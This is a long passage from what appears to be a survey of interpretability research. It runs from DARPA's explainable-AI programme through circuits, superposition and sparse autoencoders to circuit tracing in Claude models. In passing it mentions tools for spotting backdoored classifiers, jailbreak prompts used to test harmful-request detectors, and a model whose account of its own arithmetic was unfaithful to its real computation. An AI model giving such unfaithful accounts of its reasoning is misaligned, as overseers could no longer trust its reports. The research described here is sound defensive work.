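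Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* describes the three parts of the programme: learning more explainable models, designing good ways to present explanations, and understanding the psychology of explanation. Eleven teams worked on the first two parts and one on the third. DARPA assumed that the most accurate methods were also the hardest to explain, and wanted better options at every point between the most accurate and the most explainable. Some teams modified deep networks, some developed readable models, and others fitted readable models to black boxes.

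Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 presentation by the programme's manager, gives examples of what the teams built:

- A University of California, Berkeley, technique called guided zoom checks whether the evidence for a classification resembles the evidence in the training pictures, and can correct the answer if it doesn't. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft.
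- Rutgers University and GE Healthcare explained diagnoses of collapsed lungs by showing radiologists well-chosen examples. The radiologists became better at predicting the program's answer than at predicting the actual condition, so they must have learned something about its mistakes.
- A Carnegie Mellon University tool helps people find classifiers that an attacker has "poisoned", so that a hidden trigger in a picture makes them give a wrong answer. As of September 2020, a person with the tool did better than automated systems alone.

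About 12,700 people took part in the teams' user studies, 1,900 of them under a researcher's supervision. According to Turek, users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and they were most useful when the system was wrong or the case was unusual. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also worsen performance.

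The last finding fits the apartment experiments, but the claim that explanations help most when the system is wrong seems to contradict them. Turek does not say how large these effects were, and the programme's studies covered many tasks and kinds of explanation, so both results may be right in their own settings. The finding that users prefer explanations is weaker evidence of a benefit, since Hase and Bansal's students could not tell which explanations helped them.

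Some of the original plan failed. The psychologists were supposed to produce a computational model of how explanations work, but produced only descriptive ones. The agency had meant to compare all the teams on a few common problems, but decided it would learn more by letting them work on different ones. This made it harder to tell which approach was best.

When the programme ended in 2021, its managers concluded that there was no universal solution, because a developer, a commander and a regulator need different explanations. They considered careful experiments with users essential and said much work remained on measuring whether an explanation is effective. They had also found that making a system explain itself sometimes improved its accuracy, contrary to their original assumption. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes how the agency's collection of explanation software was developed after the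 programme ended as a computer vision toolkit, within a Pentagon effort to test AI systems.

### Which uses held up

The tests did not overturn the discoveries of copyright tags and message headers, because researchers had confirmed those by changing the pictures or the training data. A method that is often wrong can still help find such faults if someone checks them in this way. It is much less suitable for reassuring a doctor about a single diagnosis, when the doctor has only the map.

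Some researchers now build the attribution into the network. *MedicalPatchNet* (2026) classifies chest X-rays patch by patch, so its explanation comes from the classification itself. On the ten findings that Saporta and colleagues had studied, it scored 0.907 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, compared with 0.908 for an ordinary network. On all 14 findings in the collection, the scores were 0.902 and 0.911. Because of this design, the map is certain to reflect which patches counted, but it doesn't show what the network responded to within a patch.

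Testing has improved less than the number of new methods might suggest. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reports that developers often call their methods explainable without checking this with the intended users. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* lists work as recent as 2025 that still compares methods by removal and retraining, despite the bias towards blurry maps. In 2026 Barez and colleagues noted calls for claims about the insides of networks to be falsifiable and reproducible. Adebayo and colleagues had asked the same of saliency maps in 2018.

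## 2017 to 2022: taking networks apart into features and circuits

Saliency maps don't show the calculation between input and output. From 2017, some researchers moved from justifying single outputs to describing how a network produces all its outputs, as Pomerleau had done for a network with four hidden neurons. In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Chris Olah compared this to reverse engineering a computer program. The neurons are like the program's variables, and a researcher has to find out what they stand for before understanding the weights between them. Olah noted that interpretability research did not generally have this aim.

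This work later became known as mechanistic interpretability. Barez and colleagues write that the name caught on as researchers who had studied image networks and language models separately came to see their work as one field. According to Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, researchers in this field try to find the algorithm a network carries out, whereas older methods identify which inputs or neurons correlate with its output.

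### Matching neurons to labelled concepts

Naming neurons by eye is slow, and people may see patterns that aren't there. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the job. They combined several collections of pictures in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and other things, mostly down to the individual pixel. They counted all the neurons of a convolutional network that share a set of weights as one. For every neuron in this sense, the method works as follows:

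1. Run all the pictures through the network and record how active the neuron is at each position.
2. Find the level that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. Positions above it count as "on".
3. Enlarge the resulting map to the size of the picture and compare it with the outlines of each concept, such as "lamp".
4. Over all the pictures, divide the area that the "on" regions and the lamps share by the total area they cover.

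The neuron gets the label of the concept with the highest score, if that score is above 0.04. This is a low limit, since about 77 shared points are enough when the neuron's regions and the lamps cover 1,000 points each. But a neuron that reliably marked only the bulb of each lamp would also have a low score, so a strict limit would reject some good detectors. Bau and colleagues report that other limits changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

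They checked the labels with people, using an AlexNet trained to recognise places. In its last convolutional layer, people could make sense of 194 of the 256 neurons. Raters accepted the automatic label for 71% of these, and a description written by a person for 91%. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there partly because the collection had few words for simple patterns. The method can't find a concept that nobody has labelled, so it is less useful to a scientist hoping to find something new.

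In their most important experiment, Bau and colleagues tested whether single neurons match concepts better than random mixtures of neurons do. Szegedy's group had found that the mixtures looked just as meaningful. Suppose one neuron detects cats with activation c and another detects cars with activation r. We can replace these activations with (c + r)/√2 and (r − c)/√2, and change the next layer's weights to undo the mixing. The network still gives the same output for every input, but neither new activation stands for cats or cars alone. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation of this kind to all 256 neurons of the layer, and the number of different concepts that matched a neuron fell by 80%. Training had therefore lined up many concepts with individual neurons, even though the rotated network would have been just as accurate.

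An extended version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), received funding from DARPA's explainable AI programme and came to the same conclusion. But a label that describes when a neuron is active doesn't show that the network needs that neuron. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) removed neurons that responded very selectively to one category and found that performance fell only slightly, and only in some cases.

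### Clearer pictures of what neurons detect

Searching for the image that most activates a neuron, as Simonyan's group had done in 2013, needs no labels, but without constraints it tends to produce meaningless noise. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah and colleagues compared ways to prevent this. Shifting, rotating or resizing the image slightly at random before each step of the search worked well, because a curve or an eye still activates the neuron after the image moves, while noise that depends on exact pixel positions does not. Stronger constraints, such as a second network that has learned what photographs look like, give more realistic images but make it unclear which network a detail came from.

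A single generated image can also mislead about what causes a neuron to be active. The image generated for one neuron showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then generated several images at once, using an objective that favoured differences between them. Some had no eyes, but all had the texture of fur. The researchers also looked at photographs that activated the neuron, to see what usually activates it in practice. These confirmed that it responded to the texture of fur, and one showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

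Google Research (2017) described the pictures from successive layers as progressing from edges to textures, then to patterns and parts of objects. Zeiler and Fergus had seen much the same in 2013. Neither set of pictures showed how one layer's detectors produce the next layer's.

### Circuits in InceptionV1

Olah and others at OpenAI tried to explain this for InceptionV1, an image network from Google with about 10,000 neurons. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made three claims, which they called speculative:

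- **Features.** Networks consist of features that people can understand. Each is a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a particular mixture of neurons, and often just one neuron.
- **Circuits.** The weights that connect features form circuits, which people can also understand.
- **Universality.** Similar features and circuits form in different networks.

Their most thorough example was a family of ten neurons in an early layer, 3b, that detect curves. Each prefers a different orientation. The layers before it build up to a curve in steps:

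1. Neurons near the input detect short edges at various angles.
2. Later neurons combine edges that lie end to end into lines.
3. Lines and other simple shapes combine into rough curve detectors in layer 3a.
4. A neuron in 3b receives the activations of these rough detectors over a patch of 5 by 5 positions. From a rough detector with the same orientation, the weights are positive along the arc of the curve and close to zero or slightly negative around it. From one with the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative.

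So the 3b neuron is most active when short pieces of curve lie along an arc and all bend the right way. A curve that bends the other way suppresses it.

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) tested this account of the neurons in several ways. Cammarata sorted more than 800 pictures into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and pictures without a curve, without seeing how active one of the neurons had been. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves. But most activations are weak, and over the whole dataset curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of this neuron's total activation. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling mistakes and noise. Some pictures labelled as having no curve did contain faint ones, but the neuron could still have a rare second function. Drawings of curves activated the neurons more than almost any photograph.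 Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could also alter the activation greatly, a small version of the weakness behind adversarial examples.

The best evidence came from rebuilding the circuit. In *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), the researchers used what they had learned to set the weights of a new network by hand, without training, and its neurons responded to drawn curves much as the originals did. Rohin Shah, a researcher who summarises such work in the Alignment Newsletter, puts the new network's size at around 50,000 adjustable numbers. Many of these are rotated copies of the same pattern, so the researchers had about fifty times less to understand. He also notes that the handmade version coped less well with colours and textures. Matching responses don't prove a matching mechanism, as networks A and B showed, but the researchers took this design from the original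 weights and would have been unlikely to produce a working detector if they had badly misread them.

A circuit deeper in InceptionV1 detects dogs' heads. For three layers, separate pathways detect heads facing left and heads facing right, each suppressing the other, and then a neuron combines the two. If the circuit works this way, damaging one pathway should affect only animals facing that way. Olah reported that when the team removed a neuron for heads and necks facing right, the network misclassified animals facing right.

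The researchers were surprised to find a family of neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and smooth, blurry areas on the other. This pattern often occurs at the edge of an object in front of an out-of-focus background. The team presented the finding as a small example of people learning a useful idea from a network, which Tyka had found missing in 2016. It is unclear whether the idea is useful for more than sorting photographs.

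The third claim had the least support. Curve detectors and the detail detectors also turned up in AlexNet and other image networks, including some trained to recognize places instead of objects, but Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal. The claim matters because if every network had its own features, researchers would have to start again with each new network.

That would take a lot of work. The team expected to spend a week on the curve neurons but spent months. By 2020 they thought they understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons quite well, with the best coverage in the early layers. Olah told the audience that no one fully understood any non-trivial network.

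### A network that adds by turning a circle

A complete account was more realistic for a tiny network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 is 37 past a full turn. The network trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums.

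It does not carry digits as people do. It turns each number into a position on a circle and adds the angles, as if moving a clock hand forward twice. To do this it uses waves. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The calculation then has three steps:

1. The first weights turn the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and the 512 neurons combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, which follow from two formulas taught at school:

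 cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

 sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

3. For each possible answer c, the last weights compute

 cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) are the same for every sum, so they can be fixed weights. The result is 1 if c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise.

With k = 1, the number 100 becomes an angle of about 318.6 degrees and 50 becomes 159.3 degrees. They add up to 477.9 degrees, or 117.9 after a full turn, which is the angle for 37. But the wrong answer 38 is only 3.2 degrees away and would score 0.998, almost as much as 37. The network avoids such near-ties by adding up waves of five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which all peak together only at the right answer. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5, and an answer that is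 off by one scores 0.71 − 0.37 − 0.65 − 0.69 − 0.97, or about −2.

Nanda and colleagues found these waves by looking at the weights and activations, which repeated at regular intervals as the inputs increased. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with a single frequency explained at least 85% of the neuron's variation. To check that the network used the waves, they replaced or removed parts of the calculation. Before these changes, the network's error was about 0.00000024.

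| Change | Error afterwards |
|---|---|
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with the formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Remove all waves from the output except those of the five frequencies | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the five cosines and sines | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

A network that gave all 113 answers the same probability would have an error of 4.73, so without the ten directions this one did worse than guessing. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output also raised the error considerably. Removing everything except those five frequencies lowered it, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. These results are much harder to dismiss than a convincing picture, because the researchers replaced the real mechanism with their account of it, and a wrong account would have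 made the network perform worse.

The account also explained something odd about the training. The network soon got all its training sums right but nearly all others wrong, as if it had simply memorised them. After about 10,000 rounds of training, its accuracy on the other sums suddenly rose to almost 100%, a phenomenon known as grokking. By testing the unfinished network with only the five frequencies, and then with everything except them, Nanda and colleagues could watch the mechanism form:

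- Up to round 1,400, the network memorised, and the five frequencies played no part.
- From then until round 9,400, the waves gradually took over, although accuracy on new sums hardly changed.
- From round 9,400 to 14,000, the memorised answers faded, and the accuracy on new sums jumped.

This bears on Zhang and colleagues' 2016 question of why a network finds a general pattern when it could memorise. Training penalised large weights, and the waves solve the task with smaller weights than memorising does. Without this penalty or a similar measure, the networks did not learn to generalise. Zhang's image networks still generalised fairly well without such measures, so the explanation doesn't cover every case.

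The success depended on the task having a neat mathematical solution. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extended the approach to other operations, calls the waves elegant but specific to this kind of addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that some other operations in clock arithmetic have no such formula, which makes an exact analysis difficult. Even for addition, a full theoretical account was still missing, according to *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024). Nanda and colleagues themselves stressed how much manual work the analysis had taken, even though the network was small and solved one task with one circuit.

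### The neuron for cats and cars

Larger networks took more work to analyse, but a more basic difficulty was that some of their neurons responded to several unrelated things. When Olah and colleagues generated varied images for one neuron in a late layer of InceptionV1 in 2017, they got cats and foxes, but also cars. *Zoom In* described the same neuron as responding to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. The generated images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny bonnets as separate things, which ruled out a subtle shared property such as a rounded shape.

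Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things, make circuits very hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections between meanings, and nobody can tell from the weight alone which of them matter.

The researchers thought they could see one case arise. In layer 4c, InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by looking for windows at the top of a patch and wheels at the bottom. This neuron fed several neurons in the next layer that seemed mainly to detect dogs, and the researchers found no neuron there for cars alone. They called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. They reasoned that cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, so later layers can usually distinguish which of them a shared neuron is responding to. This interpretation was based on a single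 circuit, and Cammarata withdrew it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026).

### Three features in two dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a precise hypothesis. A layer with n neurons has room for at most n directions at right angles to one another, so it could store only n features if each had its own such direction. But when n is large, the layer has room for vastly more directions that are almost at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these directions to store more features than they have neurons, so most neurons take part in several features.

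A layer with two neurons is enough to show the principle. Three features can share it if their directions are 120 degrees apart, like the arms of a three-pointed star:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activations are the sum of the directions of all active features. To recover a feature, the next layer multiplies each of the two activations by the corresponding number in that feature's direction, adds the products, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative.

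| Active features | Activations | Readings | After clipping at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the clipping removes the two false readings of −0.5, and the next layer recovers the input exactly. When two are active, each halves the other's reading, so the next layer recovers the right features at half strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel, and the layer's activations are the same as if no feature were active.

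The arrangement is therefore useful only if features are rarely active together. If each is active 1% of the time, independently, two or more are active in about 0.03% of cases, and the next layer is almost always right. If each is active half the time, two or more are active in half of all cases. Most properties of pictures and text are rare. For example, few patches of a photograph contain a dog's head, and few words refer to any one person.

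The clipping matters as much as the rarity. If three equally important features are each active alone in turn, a layer that leaves out the third has a total squared error of 1, because that feature reads 0 when it should read 1. The star without clipping gives six false readings of −0.5, for a total of 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, so leaving a feature out is better. Clipping changes those six readings to 0, so the star makes no errors.

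Elhage and colleagues did not build such arrangements by hand. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of features x into fewer numbers and restore it, using the formula

x′ = max(0, WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the features' directions, and b is a list of constants. One network was given five features of differing importance and room for two numbers. When the features were nearly always active, the network stored only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so each active feature produces a false reading of about 0.3 for its neighbours, which clipping at zero doesn't remove. A negative constant in b can push these small readings below zero before clipping, but it also weakens the true reading. Other networks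 produced triangles and tetrahedrons.

This proved that training can lead to superposition, but only in artificial networks whose sole task was to store features the researchers had invented. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how much of this applied to real networks, and suspected that the regular shapes were partly peculiar to their setup. They also had trouble defining a feature. They didn't want to require that people understand it, since a network such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on a chemical structure that nobody knows yet. They settled for defining a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and admitted that this was slightly circular.

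If the hypothesis holds for a real network, researchers have to start by finding the directions rather than by studying individual neurons, and they don't know how many directions there are. Sparse autoencoders, which became popular from 2023, are an attempt to find them. Gorton (2024) applied them to the early layers of InceptionV1 and found that at least some neurons nobody had been able to interpret contributed to features that people could interpret.

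## Since 2023: features, circuits and single neurons in large language models

Since 2023, researchers have looked for features using sparse autoencoders, which are themselves neural networks. Each learns to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. Much of the early work came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding* calls the method "Dictionary Learning" and describes it as a way to find how a model represents ideas like "friendship", "screwdrivers" or "Paris".

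### How a sparse autoencoder works

For each token, a layer of the language model produces a list x of n numbers. The autoencoder has m features, where m is much larger than n. In the autoencoders that Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained for *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), using activations from Google's small model Gemma-2-2B, n was 2,304 and m was 73,728. Each feature j has a direction d_j, a list of n numbers that usually has a fixed overall length of 1. The calculation has two steps:

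1. The encoder computes how active each feature is, z = max(0, Wx + b), where W and b are learned weights and constants. For any one token, nearly all of the m numbers in z should be zero.
2. The decoder adds up the directions of the active features, x̂ = c + Σ_j z_j d_j, where c is another list of constants.

Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise the average, over many tokens, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_j z_j

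The first term measures how badly x̂ reproduces x, and the second penalises activity in the features. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy of x. Researchers don't specify in advance what the features should mean. After training, a person, or more often another language model, reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label for it.

In the three-feature star from the previous section, the activations are (1, 0) when only feature 1 is active. Describing them with feature 1 at strength z gives a formula value of (1 − z)² + λz. If λ is 0.1, this value is smallest at z = 0.95, a little below the true strength of 1. Newer designs avoid this underestimate by limiting the number of active features instead of penalizing their strength. TopK keeps the k most active features for each token, BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens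 at once, and JumpReLU sets any feature below a learned threshold to zero.

A more serious problem arises when features 1 and 2 are active together, giving activations of (0.5, 0.87). The correct description uses both features at full strength, with a penalty of 2λ. An autoencoder with room for a fourth direction could learn (0.5, 0.87) as a single feature, which would reduce the penalty to λ. If the two features often occur together, training favours a description containing a feature that the model doesn't have.

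### From 512 neurons to the Golden Gate Bridge

In October 2023, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues tried the method on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* describes the same problem as Batra, that networks fail in ways nobody can explain, and adds that such networks are also hard to fix or certify as safe.

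The researchers concentrated on an autoencoder with 4,096 features. Some were active on DNA sequences, others on legal language or Arabic script. A rater scored both neurons and features for interpretability on a scale that went up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, and the median feature scored 12. But the features found depended on the number of features the researchers gave the autoencoder. A small autoencoder had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, and a larger one had three. The method therefore doesn't show how many features a model has.

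The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Story So Far* describes a feature for "God" in the same small model, and the excitement that followed. People hoped to find the circuits for moral reasoning by scaling the method up, and tens of millions of dollars went into the field.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic studied a much larger model, the commercial Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. One feature was active when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian or several other languages. It was also active for photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its highest normal activation and asked the model about its physical form, the model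 answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

This is better evidence than a label alone, because changing the feature changed the output in the way the label predicts. But the researchers pushed the feature far beyond its normal range, and a direction's effect can depend on the strength of the push. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single list of numbers that made a language model do four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. Two other lists each made the model do a different task, but adding their sum made it do an unrelated one. If directions stood for concepts, a stronger push should give more of the same concept, and a sum should combine two. Hewitt trained these lists to have such effects, so ordinary features may be more predictable. Still, a model's response at one strength doesn't reliably predict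 its response at another.

The 2024 features were also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in their largest autoencoder. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with a good autoencoder's imperfect copy usually made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate relies on extrapolated curves, and Neel Nanda replied that it is hard to find the right curve for a given model. The loss is larger when researchers study circuits, because they need autoencoders at several layers.

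### Tracing a circuit through a replacement model

A list of features at one layer doesn't show how the model computed them. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for this in *Circuit Tracing*, and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Instead of copying its input, it imitates what the ordinary neurons (the MLP blocks) compute from that input. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and all later ones. For Claude 3.5 Haiku there were 30 million features.
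2. Put the transcoder in place of all the MLP blocks and keep the attention heads. The result is the replacement model.
3. Run a prompt through the original model. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original's, add the difference as a fixed correction. Also hold the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on every other, at their original values. For this prompt, the replacement model now gives exactly the same output as the original.
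4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. With the attention patterns fixed, these contributions simply add up.
5. Delete the features and connections that hardly affect the output. Those that remain form a graph that a person can try to read.
6. Change some of the features in the original model, and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

In one example, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and the "rabbit" feature influenced the words that led up to the rhyme. The researchers had expected the model to improvise until the last word and then look for a rhyme. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the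 model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a line ending in "green". The researchers made these changes in the original model, so the planning is not an artifact of the transcoder.

They also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the total, another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, that explanation was plausible but not faithful.

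Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Even these graphs omit part of the calculation. They use fixed corrections for whatever the transcoder missed, and because their attention patterns are also fixed, they can't show why a head attended to one word rather than another. It also took a person hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words.

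### Harmful requests and simple probes

If an autoencoder's features are the concepts that a model uses, they should help people do some task better than they could without them. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by comparing the features with linear probes at detecting requests for harmful help. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of all the activations at one point in the model, with weights learned from labelled examples. It needs much less computation than an autoencoder but reveals little about what it has detected.

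The researchers expected detectors built from a few meaningful features to do better on unfamiliar requests, because they should be less able to rely on accidental patterns than detectors that can use every activation. To make the test hard, they added jailbreaks, wordings designed to make a model break its rules, to some harmful prompts. They made other prompts harmless without removing the alarming words, for example by asking how many words the text contained. They trained the detectors on 4,046 examples. The final test used 3,850 examples from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmless rewordings that had not appeared in training.

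On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the linear probe scored 1.0 on the training examples and more than 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. Detectors that used a single feature could not fit the training examples. Detectors that used about 20 features could, but they still did worse than the probe on the unfamiliar examples, where the researchers had predicted they would do better. Further training of the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap.

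Part of the problem was that the autoencoder had lost relevant information. A linear probe trained on its reconstruction of the activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar test than one trained on the original activations. It may also be that "harmful intent" isn't one of the model's basic concepts and depends on the judgement of whoever labelled the examples. In that case, even a perfect list of features might need many entries to express it. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell these explanations apart, but they stopped prioritising research on autoencoders.

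Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or grammatical sentences. They simulated a practitioner who tries several ordinary methods on validation data and uses the best, then checked whether results improved when the practitioner could also choose detectors built from an autoencoder's features. With plenty of training data, the practitioner chose such a detector for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Average performance did not improve when examples were scarce or when one answer was much rarer than the other. In direct comparisons, feature-based detectors did no better than an ordinary probe when some training labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts.

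A feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" scored 0.99 at finding the phrase in English sentences, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated them into French. It did not respond to the French phrase at all. The Golden Gate Bridge feature had worked in many languages, but a well-chosen example is weak evidence of how general other features are.

Kantamneni and colleagues also explained why an earlier Anthropic study had found a small advantage for features. In their main experiments, which used only the last token of each text, feature-based detectors beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of tasks. The figure rose to 19.6% when they instead took each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, as the Anthropic study had done, but still gave the ordinary methods only the last token. It fell to 8.7% once the ordinary methods included a probe that could also use the whole text.

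Features could still do better with a different combination of task and method. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, points out that studies with better results differ in the parts of the text they use, the features they select and the methods they compare against, so the findings need not contradict each other. However, newer designs have not improved the results much. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports clear gains for its autoencoders on a standard benchmark but only marginal ones on Kantamneni's 113 tasks.

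### Recovering features that researchers planted

These comparisons measure usefulness, but they can't establish whether the features are the right ones, because nobody has a list of a real model's features. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations from known features. For the features, they picked 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and they added up an average of 20 of them, at varying strengths, to produce each list of activations. They then gave four types of autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct average number of active ones.

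| Type of autoencoder | Features recovered when all are equally common | Features recovered when some are much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7% to 9% |

In the more realistic case, with common and rare features, each of the four types accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, so by that measure alone they looked equally good. But they recovered almost only the most common features, because those do most to reduce the training error. This is a problem for safety researchers, since a sign of deception, for example, might be rare.

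TopK's near-perfect score shows that an autoencoder could find the planted features, and that small differences in design can determine whether it does. In the artificial data, unlike in a real model's activations, each feature was active independently of the others. Korznikov and colleagues think that a more realistic test would be harder.

They also applied an idea from the 2018 sanity checks for saliency maps to real language models. They trained ordinary autoencoders alongside others in which some parts stayed random, and ran the usual tests on both. In one test, a language model labels the features and predicts when they will be active. Another test edits facts by swapping features. For example, a good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

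The restricted autoencoders did surprisingly well. Their directions had to stay close to their random starting values, yet they scored 0.88 for labelling, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder, and did about as well or better at editing facts. But they could still learn a great deal, because each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees. A turn that large can give a direction a similarity (the cosine of the angle) of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to where it started, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

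Completely fixed random directions are a more demanding comparison, and they did worse than learned ones on some measures. In one type of autoencoder, the share of variation accounted for fell from 85% to 58%. In another, the score for editing facts fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. But on a test of whether any single feature can detect a topic or a sentiment, random and learned directions both scored 0.70. Among tens of thousands of features, a few will match almost any topic by chance. The experiment is mainly a reason to distrust the tests, and Korznikov and colleagues write that they don't intend it as a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

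### What the autoencoders are still good for

Even the critics found autoencoders helpful for exploring data. Smith and colleagues looked at the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts and found one that seemed to detect question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions. They corrected this before comparing the methods, so the autoencoder contributed to the linear probe's excellent score. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that distinguished ChatGPT's texts from human ones, apparently because ChatGPT's more often ended in a full stop. They could have discovered this without the autoencoder by looking at the passages that most activated an ordinary probe.

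Another case is more favourable to the autoencoder. One feature seemed to be active on ungrammatical sentences, but often didn't match the labels in CoLA, a well-known collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Many of those labels turned out to be doubtful. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the majority vote differed from the label on 25%. On sentences like these, the feature was right considerably more often than an ordinary probe, which was trained on the faulty labels.

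Features can also be used to steer a model, as with the Golden Gate Bridge. On AxBench, a benchmark published in 2025, steering with features worked less well than simple methods. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argued that the features had been badly chosen and labelled. They reported that, with better choices, autoencoders steer about as well as LoRA, a popular method that retrains a small number of added weights.

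The clearest reply to the experiments with random directions is *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), which used a language model's activations to match mathematical statements in one proof-checking language to their counterparts in another. Features helped when rare ones carried more weight than common ones, much as an unusual word is more useful in a search than "the". Without this weighting, features did worse than ordinary activations in 15 of 18 comparisons. The same number of random directions, weighted the same way, did worse than the features on every task, so for this purpose, at least, the learned directions contain something that random ones don't.

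### The case for going back to neurons

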